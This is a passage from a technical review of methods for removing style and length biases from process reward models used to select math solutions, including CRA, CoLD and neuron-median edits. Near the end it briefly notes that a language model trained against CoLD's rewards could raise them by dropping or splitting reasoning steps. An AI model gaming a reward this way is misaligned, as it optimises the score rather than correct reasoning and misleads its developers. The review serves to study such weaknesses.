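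Averaging over the feature and deleting it can give the same ranking even when the score isn't a sum. If candidate A scores above candidate B at every value of the feature, both methods rank A first, whatever prior is used for the average. This covers a PRM that adds up its evidence and then passes the total through a logistic function to get a probability. The two methods can disagree only about pairs whose order depends on the feature's value.

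The following pair is an example:

| Candidate | Score with feature | Score without | Average at 0.5/0.5 | Average at 0.8/0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

B scores higher under deletion, and also under averaging when the feature is present in half of all steps. When the feature is present in 80% of steps, averaging gives A the higher score. If w is the weight on the feature's presence, A's average is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.6 + 0.1w, so the order changes at w = 0.6 even though the solutions themselves stay the same.

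The choice of prior therefore needs a justification. When motivating the method, Song and colleagues describe equal weights of 0.5 as a common assumption, but the method itself uses the observed frequencies. These can be far from equal, since a sparse autoencoder is meant to produce features that are usually inactive. For a feature present in 5% of steps, the observed frequencies give A 0.33 and B 0.605, close to the 0.3 and 0.6 from deletion. CRA with an observed prior is thus nearly the same as deletion for rare features, and the averaging is mainly worthwhile for common ones.

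The observed frequency also depends on whose steps one counts. If one language model uses a phrase in 80% of its steps and another uses it in 20%, the pooled frequency depends on how many solutions each model contributed. The adjustment formula requires the distribution in the population being asked about. When choosing among one model's solutions to one problem, that population would be the model's own steps on similar problems, because the comparison already holds two confounders fixed, the writer and the problem. A developer who is unsure which prior to use can calculate the weight at which the two leading candidates swap ranks. If every plausible prior lies on the same side of that weight, the choice of prior doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher.

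Deletion also has a weakness, because zero may not be a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about language model components and lists alternatives, such as a component's mean activation or its activation on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. For a single feature, CRA's average is the same as repeatedly replacing the feature's value with one from a random other step and averaging the results, apart from the rounding to midpoints.

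Scoring a step once with the feature set to its mean activation takes less computation than averaging the step's scores over the feature's values, but the two results can differ. Suppose a feature is 0 in half of all steps and 2 in the other half, and a step's score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 once the feature exceeds 0.5. The average of the two scores is 0.6, but the score at the mean activation of 1 is 0.9.

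### Results by model

Song and colleagues tested CRA with two PRMs and three language models, using beam searches that kept the four best partial solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with the original scores and then with the adjusted ones.

| Language model | PRM | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Math-Shepherd | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
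| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |
| Mean | | 57.3 → 60.2 | 77.9 → 79.5 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons. Song and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the smallest gain, 0.3 points on GSM8K, amounts to about four of its 1,319 test problems. The gains on MATH are larger, between 2.0 and 3.6 points. Narrowing the beam from four partial solutions to two left the averages almost unchanged.

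The adjustment raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 3.4 points with Math-Shepherd and 2.3 with Qwen's PRM, but changing the PRM often helped more than adjusting it. With Llama-3.2-3B, switching from Math-Shepherd to the unadjusted Qwen PRM raised accuracy on MATH by 5.6 points, while adjusting Math-Shepherd raised it by 3.4. On MATH, the adjustment helped more than the switch only with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On GSM8K, it also helped more with Llama-3.2-3B (2.6 points against 2.0).

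The gains are also modest relative to the problem CRA is meant to solve. Wrong steps with high scores occurred in 49.5% of the failures in these experiments. CRA recovered 2.9 points on MATH, but if that share holds for all six combinations there, failures with such steps occurred on about 21% of problems.

Song and colleagues also found that the edit lowered the scores of wrong but high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected normal steps. When they applied the same procedure to randomly chosen features as a control, the scores of both groups barely changed. The edit can lower a single step's score much more than the average. In a problem about a triangle and a square with equal perimeters, one step treated the triangle's area as its perimeter. The edit lowered that step's score from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search then found the right answer.

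This control shows that the selected features affect the PRM more than random ones do, but it is less clear that they affect errors in particular. Suppose an edit moved every score a fifth of the way towards an overall mean of 0.7. Wrong steps that averaged 0.9 would lose 0.04. If normal steps made up most of the data, their average would barely change, because the rises and falls would cancel. Such an edit leaves the order of the steps unchanged, so it cannot explain the gains in accuracy, but it would produce the two reported averages without treating errors differently from other steps. Comparing wrong steps with correct steps that had equally high scores would distinguish the two explanations.

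Changing random features is also a weak control, because many of them are inactive in any given step or have little influence on the score. A stricter control would use random features that are active as often and as strongly as the selected ones.

### Whether this is a backdoor adjustment

CRA could work without being what its derivation describes, and the derivation has several gaps. The first comes from the shifting meaning of Y noted earlier, since no single meaning fits every step of the argument:

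- If Y is correctness, the arrow from Z to Y should not exist, because Song and colleagues define Z as features unrelated to correctness. There is then no backdoor path to block.
- If Y is the label, annotators' tastes can create the arrow, but the method uses the PRM's scores in place of labels.
- If Y is the PRM's output, editing the activation does measure how Y responds to Z inside the PRM. The result describes the PRM and has no direct bearing on biased annotation.

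Next comes the claim that a confounded PRM only detects the spurious feature. For a feature that is either present or absent, Song and colleagues start from a correct identity, their equation 3:

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X).

They then suppose that steps with the feature get good labels far more often than steps without it, or P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) ≫ P(Y = 1 | Z = 0). From this they conclude that, for the particular step x, E[Y | X = x, Z = 1] is close to 1 and E[Y | X = x, Z = 0] is close to 0. That gives their equation 4, E[Y | X = x] ≈ P(Z = 1 | X = x).

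The conclusion does not follow, because the two rates are averages over many steps and do not determine the rate for any particular step. Suppose annotators label every step correctly, regardless of style, but 95% of polished steps are valid and only 5% of plain ones are. The rates of good labels are then 0.95 and 0.05, a gap as large as the argument requires. Yet every valid plain step gets a good label, and no invalid polished step does. A PRM fitted to these labels could judge validity perfectly. Equation 4 requires the stronger assumption that annotators respond to style and ignore validity, which is the extreme case in which adjustment cannot help.

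The adjusted score is a partial dependence, which statisticians compute by averaging a model's prediction over some inputs while holding the others fixed. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a result by Zhao and Hastie that this average is also a causal effect on the real outcome if the inputs averaged over satisfy the backdoor criterion. Averaging therefore cannot make the score causal by itself. The selected features must also be common causes of the reasoning and its label, but Song and colleagues select them by a t-test that does not examine causes. Features computed from the text also violate overlap, so the data contain no labels for the edited versions.

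### What the t-test selects

Song and colleagues treat any feature that passes the screen as part of the confounder. But the two groups differ in correctness as well as score, because the normal group contains all the correct steps and the other group contains only incorrect ones. A feature that the PRM uses to detect errors can therefore pass the screen.

Consider an invented set of 10,000 steps and a feature that marks errors:

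| Steps | Number | Share with the feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, high score | 1,000 | 30% |
| Wrong, low score | 1,000 | 80% |
| Correct | 8,000 | 5% |

The feature is active in 30% of the wrong but high-scoring steps and in 13% of the normal ones. If it takes only the values 0 and 1, t is about 11, far above the threshold. Suppose it lowers the score by 0.5 whenever it is active. Since it is active in 15% of all steps, averaging replaces this deduction with one of 0.075 for every step. A wrong step that the PRM had scored low partly because of this feature gains 0.425, and the feature no longer distinguishes it from other steps.

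The reported averages could hide such damage. In this example, wrong steps with low scores gain 0.325 on average and correct steps lose 0.05. The mean for the whole normal group falls by only 0.008, because there are eight times as many correct steps as wrong ones.

The best reply to this objection comes from Song and colleagues' own measurements. In the example, the wrong but high-scoring steps also gain 0.075 on average, whereas CRA lowered the scores of such steps by about 0.04. On balance, then, the features it edited had been raising those scores. Accuracy also rose with both PRMs and all three language models, which would be surprising if the edit mainly erased evidence of errors. These results give good reason to think that harmful features outweigh useful ones in the selected set. The set may still contain some useful features, however, and leaving those unedited might increase the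 gains.

The absolute value in the screen causes a similar problem. It lets through features that are much less active in wrong but high-scoring steps than in normal ones, and a feature that marks careful checking would probably fit this pattern. A developer could exclude such features, then test deleting each remaining one and select it only if the scores of wrong steps fall.

Features can pass for reasons unrelated to errors or style. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions and found features that cleanly separated the two groups. But 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, against 69% of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward solutions were much longer. Given one solution from each group, a classifier that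 used only the text's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section was closed ranked the high-reward solution above the low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier based on words and phrases did so 75% to 83% of the time. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly marked whether a solution was complete.

Something similar could happen in CRA. Wrong steps probably come more often from hard problems, so a feature that responds to conic-section vocabulary could pass the screen because problems about hyperbolas are hard. Comparing steps from the same problem would remove this difference in difficulty. Comparing high-scoring wrong steps with low-scoring ones would also hold validity fixed, although choosing steps by their score can itself create associations.

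In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that other researchers' methods would select as signs of reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For 248 of the others, a language model wrote texts that activated the feature without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 reliably tracked reasoning.

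This result partly supports Song and colleagues, because they are looking for features of wording, which a contrast between two groups of text seems likely to find. But wording also indicates the subject of a problem and the kind of step. Ma and colleagues' tests could be adapted to distinguish features that reflect phrasing from those that reflect subject or kind of step. If inserting "clearly" into an unrelated step activates a selected feature, the feature probably reflects phrasing. If only the vocabulary of one topic activates it, editing it will not correct a stylistic bias.

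### What the edit does to the activation

After the edit, the PRM receives a reconstruction of its activation, which would differ from the original activation even if no feature had changed. Song and colleagues compare CRA with the original PRM, so their gains combine the effects of the edit and the reconstruction. They do not report accuracy with an unedited reconstruction.

The reconstruction may lose exactly the information that matters. Ma and colleagues analyse a simple model in which an activation contains a fixed cue, such as a recurring word, and a varied part spread over k − 1 directions. When the penalty on active features has strength λ and the varied part has size b, the share of the varied part that survives is at most

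√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

If λ/b is 0.2, at most 48% survives when the varied part covers 100 directions, and at most 5% when it covers 400. The cue is much easier to keep because a stock phrase is always the same, while valid arguments take many forms. A sparse reconstruction could therefore preserve style better than validity. Ma and colleagues present this as an idealised model, not a description of real training.

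The random-feature control is also evidence against this concern, because it used the same encoder and decoder and the scores hardly changed. If Song and colleagues measured those changes from the PRM's original scores, the reconstruction error must have little effect on the scores on average. But beam search often chooses between candidates with close scores, and small changes can reorder them. Reporting the accuracy of beam search with random features would show whether the reconstruction error affects its results.

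A small change to the method would make the question unnecessary. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image models, keeps the original activation and adds only the difference that the edit makes. In CRA's notation, with z̃ for the edited features, the new activation would be

h + W_d(z̃ − z).

If the edit changes nothing, the activation stays exactly as it was, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct remains in place.

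Another concern is that a single feature may represent several properties. The autoencoder for layer 16 of Math-Shepherd ended training with about 3,600 active features per token, down from about 4,100. That is 11% of its features and nearly as many as the 4,096 numbers in the activation it describes. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an autoencoder with too many or too few active features mixes several concepts into one feature. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, the same number as for Math-Shepherd, on two small language models. The features were most useful for detecting known concepts when about 200 were active, and they showed clear signs of mixing at 2,000.

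The best number for a 7-billion-parameter PRM may be higher. Many of the 3,600 features may also be only faintly active, since the autoencoder has no threshold below which a feature counts as off. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, an autoencoder with too many active features still learned many of the true ones. But 3,600 is eighteen times 200, so changing a "style" feature may also change other things about the step. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training several autoencoders with different numbers of active features and comparing how much the features' directions overlap, since high overlap is a sign of mixing.

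When several features pass the screen, the edit formula sets all of them to the same value z, even though their scales may differ. If one feature ranges from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 10, a shared value of 5 would be ten times the first one's maximum. The features may also never be active together in real text. Copying the values of all selected features from one randomly chosen step, and repeating this for many steps, would keep their scales and usual combinations.

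Edits to more than one layer would also interact. *ReSAE* (2026) points out that when a method replaces activations in several layers, the earlier replacements alter the inputs to later autoencoders, which can then drift away from the activations those autoencoders were trained on. If CRA edits only the last token of a step, however, later layers can still receive the feature from earlier tokens.

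Song and colleagues train an autoencoder for every layer but do not say which layers they edit when scoring, how many features passed the screen, or how many bins they used. The paper links to its code on GitHub, and anyone reproducing the results will need to settle these details before running it.

A reproduction could also test whether the backdoor adjustment itself helps by running the same beam search twice, once with the selected features deleted and once with them averaged, using h + W_d(z̃ − z) in both cases. If the two runs solve equally many problems, the benefit comes from finding and suppressing the features, and the backdoor formula adds only computation.

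## Correcting process rewards for step length

Length is easier to correct for than style because a program can count a step's tokens. A developer can therefore adjust the PRM's score without access to its activations. The simplest methods subtract an amount that depends only on length. CoLD trains a second model to estimate how much to subtract. Every method has to remove the effect of length on the score while keeping the part that reflects correctness, which is hard when correct and incorrect steps tend to differ in length.

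### A fixed penalty

The simplest correction charges every token the same amount:

adjusted score = r − αℓ,

where r is the PRM's score for a step, ℓ is the step's length in tokens and α is the penalty per token. A sensible α depends on how much step lengths vary. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens for the steps in PRM800K. If one step is longer than another by that much, α = 0.0001 costs it 0.007, α = 0.001 costs it 0.07 and α = 0.01 costs it 0.72. The last of these would outweigh most differences between scores that run from 0 to 1.

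The effect of a length penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied a penalty of 0.001 per character to reward models that score whole chat responses. The penalty had no effect on most models trained by direct preference optimisation, because their rewards are large. Across 33 conventional reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, and the penalty left models preferring short responses.

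Penalising length also makes sense only if the reward model favours longer solutions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K solutions, some of which a language model had rewritten to be two to three times as long. One model preferred the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Three others also did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and a penalty would make all four even worse in those cases. The fifth had the opposite bias, with 49.5% for concise correct solutions and 83.7% for verbose ones.

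Even for a reward model that favours length, one value of α may not suit every length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a non-linear relation between length and reward, which a straight line cannot fit.

If a solution's score is its lowest step score, a large α selects the solution whose longest step is shortest. Splitting the same argument into more steps then raises the score without making the solution shorter.

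### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues estimate the correction from the scores, so they don't have to choose α. They assume that a score is the sum of the response's quality and a bias that depends only on the response's length. If average quality is the same at every length, any difference between the average scores at two lengths comes from the bias, so subtracting the average score for a response's length from its score removes the bias.

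They estimate the average in two ways. Uniform averaging takes the mean score of all responses within a fixed distance of the response's own length. Local regression fits a weighted straight line around each length, using a chosen fraction of the data. If D is the distance to the furthest response in that fraction, a response at distance d gets the weight

(1 − (d/D)³)³.

The method then repeats the fit with less weight on responses far from the line, so a few unusual scores have little influence. It needs no labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one CPU. It requires equal quality at every length, enough data at each length, and a bias that changes slowly with length.

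On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses, local regression raised the accuracy of the 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points, or 3.1 when combined with the fixed penalty. It also reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward to 0.02. But the shorter response is the correct choice in 60% of RewardBench pairs, and in about 90% of those in one difficult subset. Huang and colleagues got the largest gain by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which overcorrects and favours short responses. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching the benchmark's bias towards short responses.

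The assumption about quality is the weak point for reasoning. Suppose an unbiased scorer gives 1 to every correct step and 0 to every incorrect one, and that 30% of short steps and 70% of long steps are correct. The average score is then 0.3 for short steps and 0.7 for long ones. Subtracting these averages gives:

| | Short step | Long step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect | −0.3 | −0.7 |

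The scorer had no length bias, but after the correction long steps score 0.4 lower than short steps of the same validity. Correct steps still rank above incorrect ones because this scorer separates them perfectly. A real PRM's scores for correct and incorrect steps overlap. If the average score for each length stayed the same, but a correct long step scored 0.6 and an incorrect short step 0.4, the adjusted scores would be −0.1 and 0.1, and the incorrect step would rank higher.

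Best-of-N selection chooses among solutions to the same problem, so what matters is how length relates to correctness among those solutions. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten solutions to each of 150 problems from two small reasoning models and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong solutions were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for one model and 5,910 longer for the other. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also compared solutions to the same question. It found that shorter solutions were more often correct for reasoning models, but found no stable relation for other models.

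Comparisons across problems are harder to interpret because difficult problems may cause both errors and longer responses. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer for nearly all the models it tested, and ruled out truncation as the only cause. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong responses to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged fewer than 3,000.

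These results concern whole solutions, and step lengths may behave differently. Still, if longer solutions are more often wrong, an accurate scorer will give them lower scores on average. Local regression would treat this as a bias against length and raise their scores.

Difficulty can distort the correction even if length and correctness are unrelated within each problem. Hard problems tend to produce long text and low scores, so a curve fitted to all problems together slopes downwards. Subtracting this curve from the scores would favour longer solutions to the same problem. A developer can prevent this by subtracting each problem's average score and average length before fitting the curve.

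Over-correction occurs in practice. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained chat reward models on human comparisons of answers. They classified each comparison as length-sensitive or length-neutral based on the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. A debiasing method called Odin reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.51 to −0.07, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 57.9%. The error rate fell from 64% to 39% on length-neutral comparisons and rose from 19% to 45% on length-sensitive ones.

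Bu and colleagues instead predict from the prompt how much length should count. Their method reached 63.2% accuracy with a correlation of −0.02. Knowing the prompt helps predict that a proof needs more text than a sum, but not which of two long steps is padded.

A developer can also avoid this problem by using correctness labels to compare scores with step lengths separately among correct and incorrect steps. In the example, the unbiased scorer's scores are unrelated to length within either group, so they need no correction. One version of CoLD is trained on this principle.

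### How CoLD estimates the effect of length

Zheng and colleagues use a language model with 0.5 billion parameters as a "bias estimator". It reads a step and outputs a number b. In the simpler version of CoLD, the PRM stays as it is and the adjusted score is r − λb, where λ sets the strength of the correction. To train the estimator, they minimise

λ_corr(ρ₀² + ρ₁²) + cross-entropy.

Here ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between the adjusted score and length among steps labelled incorrect and correct, respectively, and λ_corr sets their weight. The cross-entropy term favours adjusted scores that predict the label. Without it, random scores would achieve a low loss because they have no correlation with length. Training takes about three hours on one consumer graphics card.

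A step's score can depend on its length even when the two have zero correlation. For example, the correlation is zero if otherwise identical steps of 20, 50 and 80 tokens score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4.

The full version trains the PRM and the estimator together. It multiplies the PRM's output r by σ(b), where b is the estimator's output and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and fits the product to the labels. Zheng and colleagues reason that the labels are biased towards long steps, so the product should be too. They want σ(b) to capture the effect of length so that r represents correctness. To encourage this, they add 0.1ρ_r² to the PRM's loss and subtract 0.5ρ_b² from the estimator's, where ρ_r and ρ_b are the correlations of r and b with length.

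This design builds on *Loose lips sink ships*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside a much smaller one meant to learn only length. Both methods add noise to the smaller model's input to prevent it from scoring the content. *Loose lips sink ships* adds random numbers to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. CoLD shifts each token's position in the vocabulary by a random amount, up to five places, which changes most of the words but preserves the number of tokens. Without the noise, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus. Shifts of up to ten or fifteen places worked about as well as shifts of up to five.

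Joint training has some problems that a developer should know about before copying it:

- It measures ρ_r over all steps together, which can bring back over-correction. If half the steps in the earlier example are long, the perfect scorer has a correlation of 0.4 with length. The extra term in the loss is then 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016. This is small, but it still pushes the PRM away from the right scores.
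- Squaring ρ_b rewards a strong correlation in either direction, so b could fall as length rises. The paper's pseudocode also reverses the sign of this term in the estimator's update, which would push the correlation towards zero.
- The product r · σ(b) lies between 0 and 1, but the loss passes it through σ again, which gives a number between 0.5 and 0.73. The loss therefore pushes the product towards 0 for any group of similar steps with less than 50% good labels, and towards 1 for any group with more than 73%. Differences within those ranges are lost.

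### What the scoring formula does

To score a new step, CoLD subtracts c · σ(b) and a length penalty from the product, where c is a constant that the developer chooses. The formula simplifies to

adjusted score = σ(b)(r − c) − αℓ.

The value of c determines whether a larger σ(b) helps or harms a step. For a step with r = 0.9, the first term is:

| | σ(b) = 0.4 | σ(b) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1.1 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
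| c = 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

If σ(b) rises with length, c = 1.1 penalises verbosity and c = 0.7 rewards it. The separate length penalty would rarely offset that reward, because at α = 0.0001, the value used in the main results, the longer step would need 800 extra tokens to cancel its gain of 0.08. Any step with r above c benefits from a larger σ(b), and only a c of at least 1 rules this out.

Yet 0.7 was the best of the five values tested when MetaMath-Mistral-7B wrote the solutions, while 1.1 was best for Llama-3-70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the best value depends on how verbose the language model is. But if rewarding long, high-scoring steps gives the best accuracy, the improvement probably doesn't come only from removing a preference for length, and the estimator may have learned something besides length.

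The counterfactual argument behind the formula doesn't support c = 1.1 either. The target is the difference between the actual step's score and the score of an incorrect step of the same length. Under the product model, if the PRM gives incorrect steps an r of 0.2, the incorrect step's score is 0.2σ(b), so c should be 0.2. A step with r = 0.9 then gets 0.7σ(b), which still rises with σ(b). Subtraction cannot remove the effect of length here because the product makes the effect of correctness depend on length. Since r can never reach 1.1, c = 1.1 does not represent any incorrect step and is simply a penalty.

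The correction can also go too far and score a long step below a short one that has a lower reward. With c = 1.1, a long step with r = 0.8 and σ(b) = 0.8 gets −0.24, while a short step with r = 0.6 and σ(b) = 0.4 gets −0.20. The effect may often be smaller. In a case study, the estimator gave 0.33 to a step that computes a radius and 0.26 to a short final step, a difference that would change the score of a step with r = 0.9 by only 0.014.

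Ranking steps by r alone would avoid the problem, since joint training already pushes r to be independent of length. *Loose lips sink ships* does this by discarding its smaller model after training. Zheng and colleagues' ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, always keep the estimator when the PRM is jointly trained, so they don't show whether the subtraction helps.

With c = 1.1, every adjusted score is negative, so the usual threshold of 0.5 no longer works. Multiplying step scores also fails, because two negative scores have a positive product. Zheng and colleagues use the lowest step score, which avoids the multiplication problem.

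### Accuracy in best-of-16 selection

The main experiment used a PRM trained on PRM800K to choose among 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500 and GSM-Plus. These are the results for solutions by Llama-3-70B:

| Correction | MATH500 | Average of both sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Local regression | 39.0% | 54.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 44.8% | 58.2% |
| Bias estimator | 44.8% | 58.2% |
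| Bias estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Joint training | 48.2% | 60.7% |
| Joint training and penalty (full CoLD) | 49.2% | 61.5% |

The paper reports an average of 47.2% for local regression, but its results for the two problem sets average 54.3%. For the fixed penalty on MATH500, it reports 44.8% in one table and 43.2% in another.

Local regression solved 29 fewer MATH500 problems than the uncorrected PRM. Over-correction could explain this, but the experiment does not test the cause. Full CoLD solved 22 more than the uncorrected PRM. On MATH500, neither the estimator nor the penalty helped alone, but together they added 3.2 points.

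The gains were smaller for the two weaker language models. Full CoLD raised accuracy on MATH500 from 37.0% to 37.2% for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and from 30.4% to 31.4% for MuggleMath-13B. On GSM-Plus, it added 1.9 and 1.2 points, respectively. The ablation table for MetaMath-Mistral-7B lists the uncorrected MATH500 result as 30.4%, which is MuggleMath-13B's figure. This makes the gain look like 6.8 points instead of 0.2.

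Zheng and colleagues also applied the simpler version, with the penalty, to three existing PRMs: Math-Shepherd, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and EurusPRM, which learns from labels for whole solutions. With the same two weaker language models, this gave twelve comparisons:

| Language model and PRM | MATH500 | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, Math-Shepherd | 32.6 → 32.6 | 59.9 → 60.4 |
| MetaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 36.4 → 39.4 | 62.8 → 62.5 |
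| MetaMath, EurusPRM | 43.2 → 42.0 | 65.4 → 64.8 |
| MuggleMath, Math-Shepherd | 28.6 → 28.8 | 59.2 → 59.1 |
| MuggleMath, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 30.2 → 31.8 | 60.8 → 60.3 |
| MuggleMath, EurusPRM | 34.0 → 34.6 | 57.6 → 57.9 |

With existing PRMs, CoLD raised accuracy in six of twelve comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. Only the two gains with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on MATH500 were statistically significant. The selected solutions became significantly shorter in all twelve comparisons, so for these PRMs there is much stronger evidence that CoLD selects shorter solutions than that it selects better ones.

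The choice of candidates makes even the reduction in length hard to interpret. Eight of the 16 solutions came directly from the language model, and the other eight were artificially lengthened versions. When an original and its longer copy are equally correct, choosing the original shortens the result without affecting accuracy. If the two often had nearly equal scores, that could explain why a penalty of only 0.01 per 100 tokens reduced the average length of the solutions the jointly trained PRM selected on MATH500 from 495 to 313 tokens.

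The lengthened copies also handicap the uncorrected PRM if it gives longer solutions higher scores, since some of them are copies of wrong solutions. A test with 16 unedited solutions would show how much the correction helps in ordinary use. It would also be useful to compare against the uncorrected PRM choosing among just the eight originals, because a correction that only avoided the copies would match that result.

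The results also depend on α. The table gives full CoLD's average accuracy over the two problem sets:

| α | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.7% | 35.3% | 32.6% |
| 0.01 | 56.8% | 40.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.001 | 60.6% | 47.9% | 44.4% |
| 0.0001 | 61.5% | 49.3% | 45.9% |
| 0.00001 | 60.6% | 48.1% | 44.9% |
| No correction | 57.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% |

Zheng and colleagues describe the method as robust within a reasonable range of α. That holds for Llama-3-70B, where three of the five α values beat the uncorrected PRM by at least 2.7 points. For the two weaker language models, the best α gains only 1.1 points, and an α ten times larger does worse than no correction. The sweep used the same problems as the main experiment, so a developer who chose α from this table would probably see a smaller gain on new problems.

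### Other tests of CoLD

On ProcessBench, full CoLD had an average F1 score of 60.9, against 56.5 for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K. The two were nearly equal on GSM8K (68.6 and 68.2), and the gap was largest on Omni-MATH (51.3 and 44.3). Both PRMs have 7 billion parameters and were trained on the same human labels, but their training differed in other ways. Zheng and colleagues do not give a result for their own PRM without the length correction, so the correction may account for little of the 4.4-point difference.

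They also tested CoLD on MATH500 solutions by two stronger language models. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B (26 problems) and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 (10 problems). The selected solutions were about 30% shorter. These gains suggest that CoLD also helps stronger language models, although the gain for DeepSeek-V3.1 is small.

In a reinforcement learning test, Zheng and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The appendix describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with six solutions per problem, but the main text names a different model. The paper shows the results only as a plot, so the size of any improvement is hard to judge.

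During training, the language model could also exploit weaknesses that matter less when selecting finished solutions. If the reward is the sum of the step scores and c is 1.1, each extra step lowers the total. Five steps at −0.08 each give −0.4, and ten give −0.8, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out steps. If c is 0.7, steps that score above 0.7 usually add to the total, so the model can raise its reward by splitting its reasoning into more of them. A developer who trains with CoLD should therefore record the number of steps and their validity as well as their length.

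## Suppressing spurious features in activations or during training

Polish and politeness are harder to measure than length, but a reward model's activations may encode them, so a developer can try to remove them there. Unlike CRA, several recent methods do this without averaging over the feature's values. Most edit a trained reward model, and one changes how the model learns. Their developers built them for reward models that score whole responses and did not test them on PRMs. The evidence about reasoning therefore comes from final answers and from comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions.

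### Holding neurons at their median

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, use five features that a program can measure: a response's length in characters, its paragraph breaks, the share of its tokens that also occur in the prompt, its exclamation marks and its markers for bold text. For each feature, they compute its rank correlation with every neuron's activation at the last token, using 500 examples from RewardBench. They select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. When the reward model scores a new response, they set each of those neurons to its median activation over the 500 examples.

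For each of the five features, k can take seven values from 50 to 5,000, which gives 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. Shinoda and colleagues used an optimiser to try 100 of them. The best setting edited 21,500 neurons (1.7%) in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, but 1,900 (0.085%) in the larger FsfairX.

The causal argument treats these neurons as a mediator between the response and the reward. If m\* stands for the medians, the comparison between responses x₁ and x₂ becomes

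r(x₁, m\*) − r(x₂, m\*),

which is called a controlled direct effect. A reward model is a program, so the edit really does set the mediator, and nobody has to estimate this effect from observational data. The doubtful assumption is that the selected neurons carry only the spurious feature. If longer answers tend to contain more correct detail, a neuron that responds to detail will also correlate with length.

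This table gives accuracy on RewardBench, split by whether the preferred response was the longer or the shorter one:

| Reward model and correction | Preferred is longer | Preferred is shorter | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| GRM, neuron medians | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| FsfairX, none | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| FsfairX, neuron medians | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
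| FsfairX, local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their edit helps one group without harming the other. This is true for length, but the gains are tiny, and FsfairX's 17-point gap between the groups does not shrink. For paragraph breaks, the edit should have helped in comparisons where the preferred response had fewer breaks, but accuracy on these fell by about 1 point.

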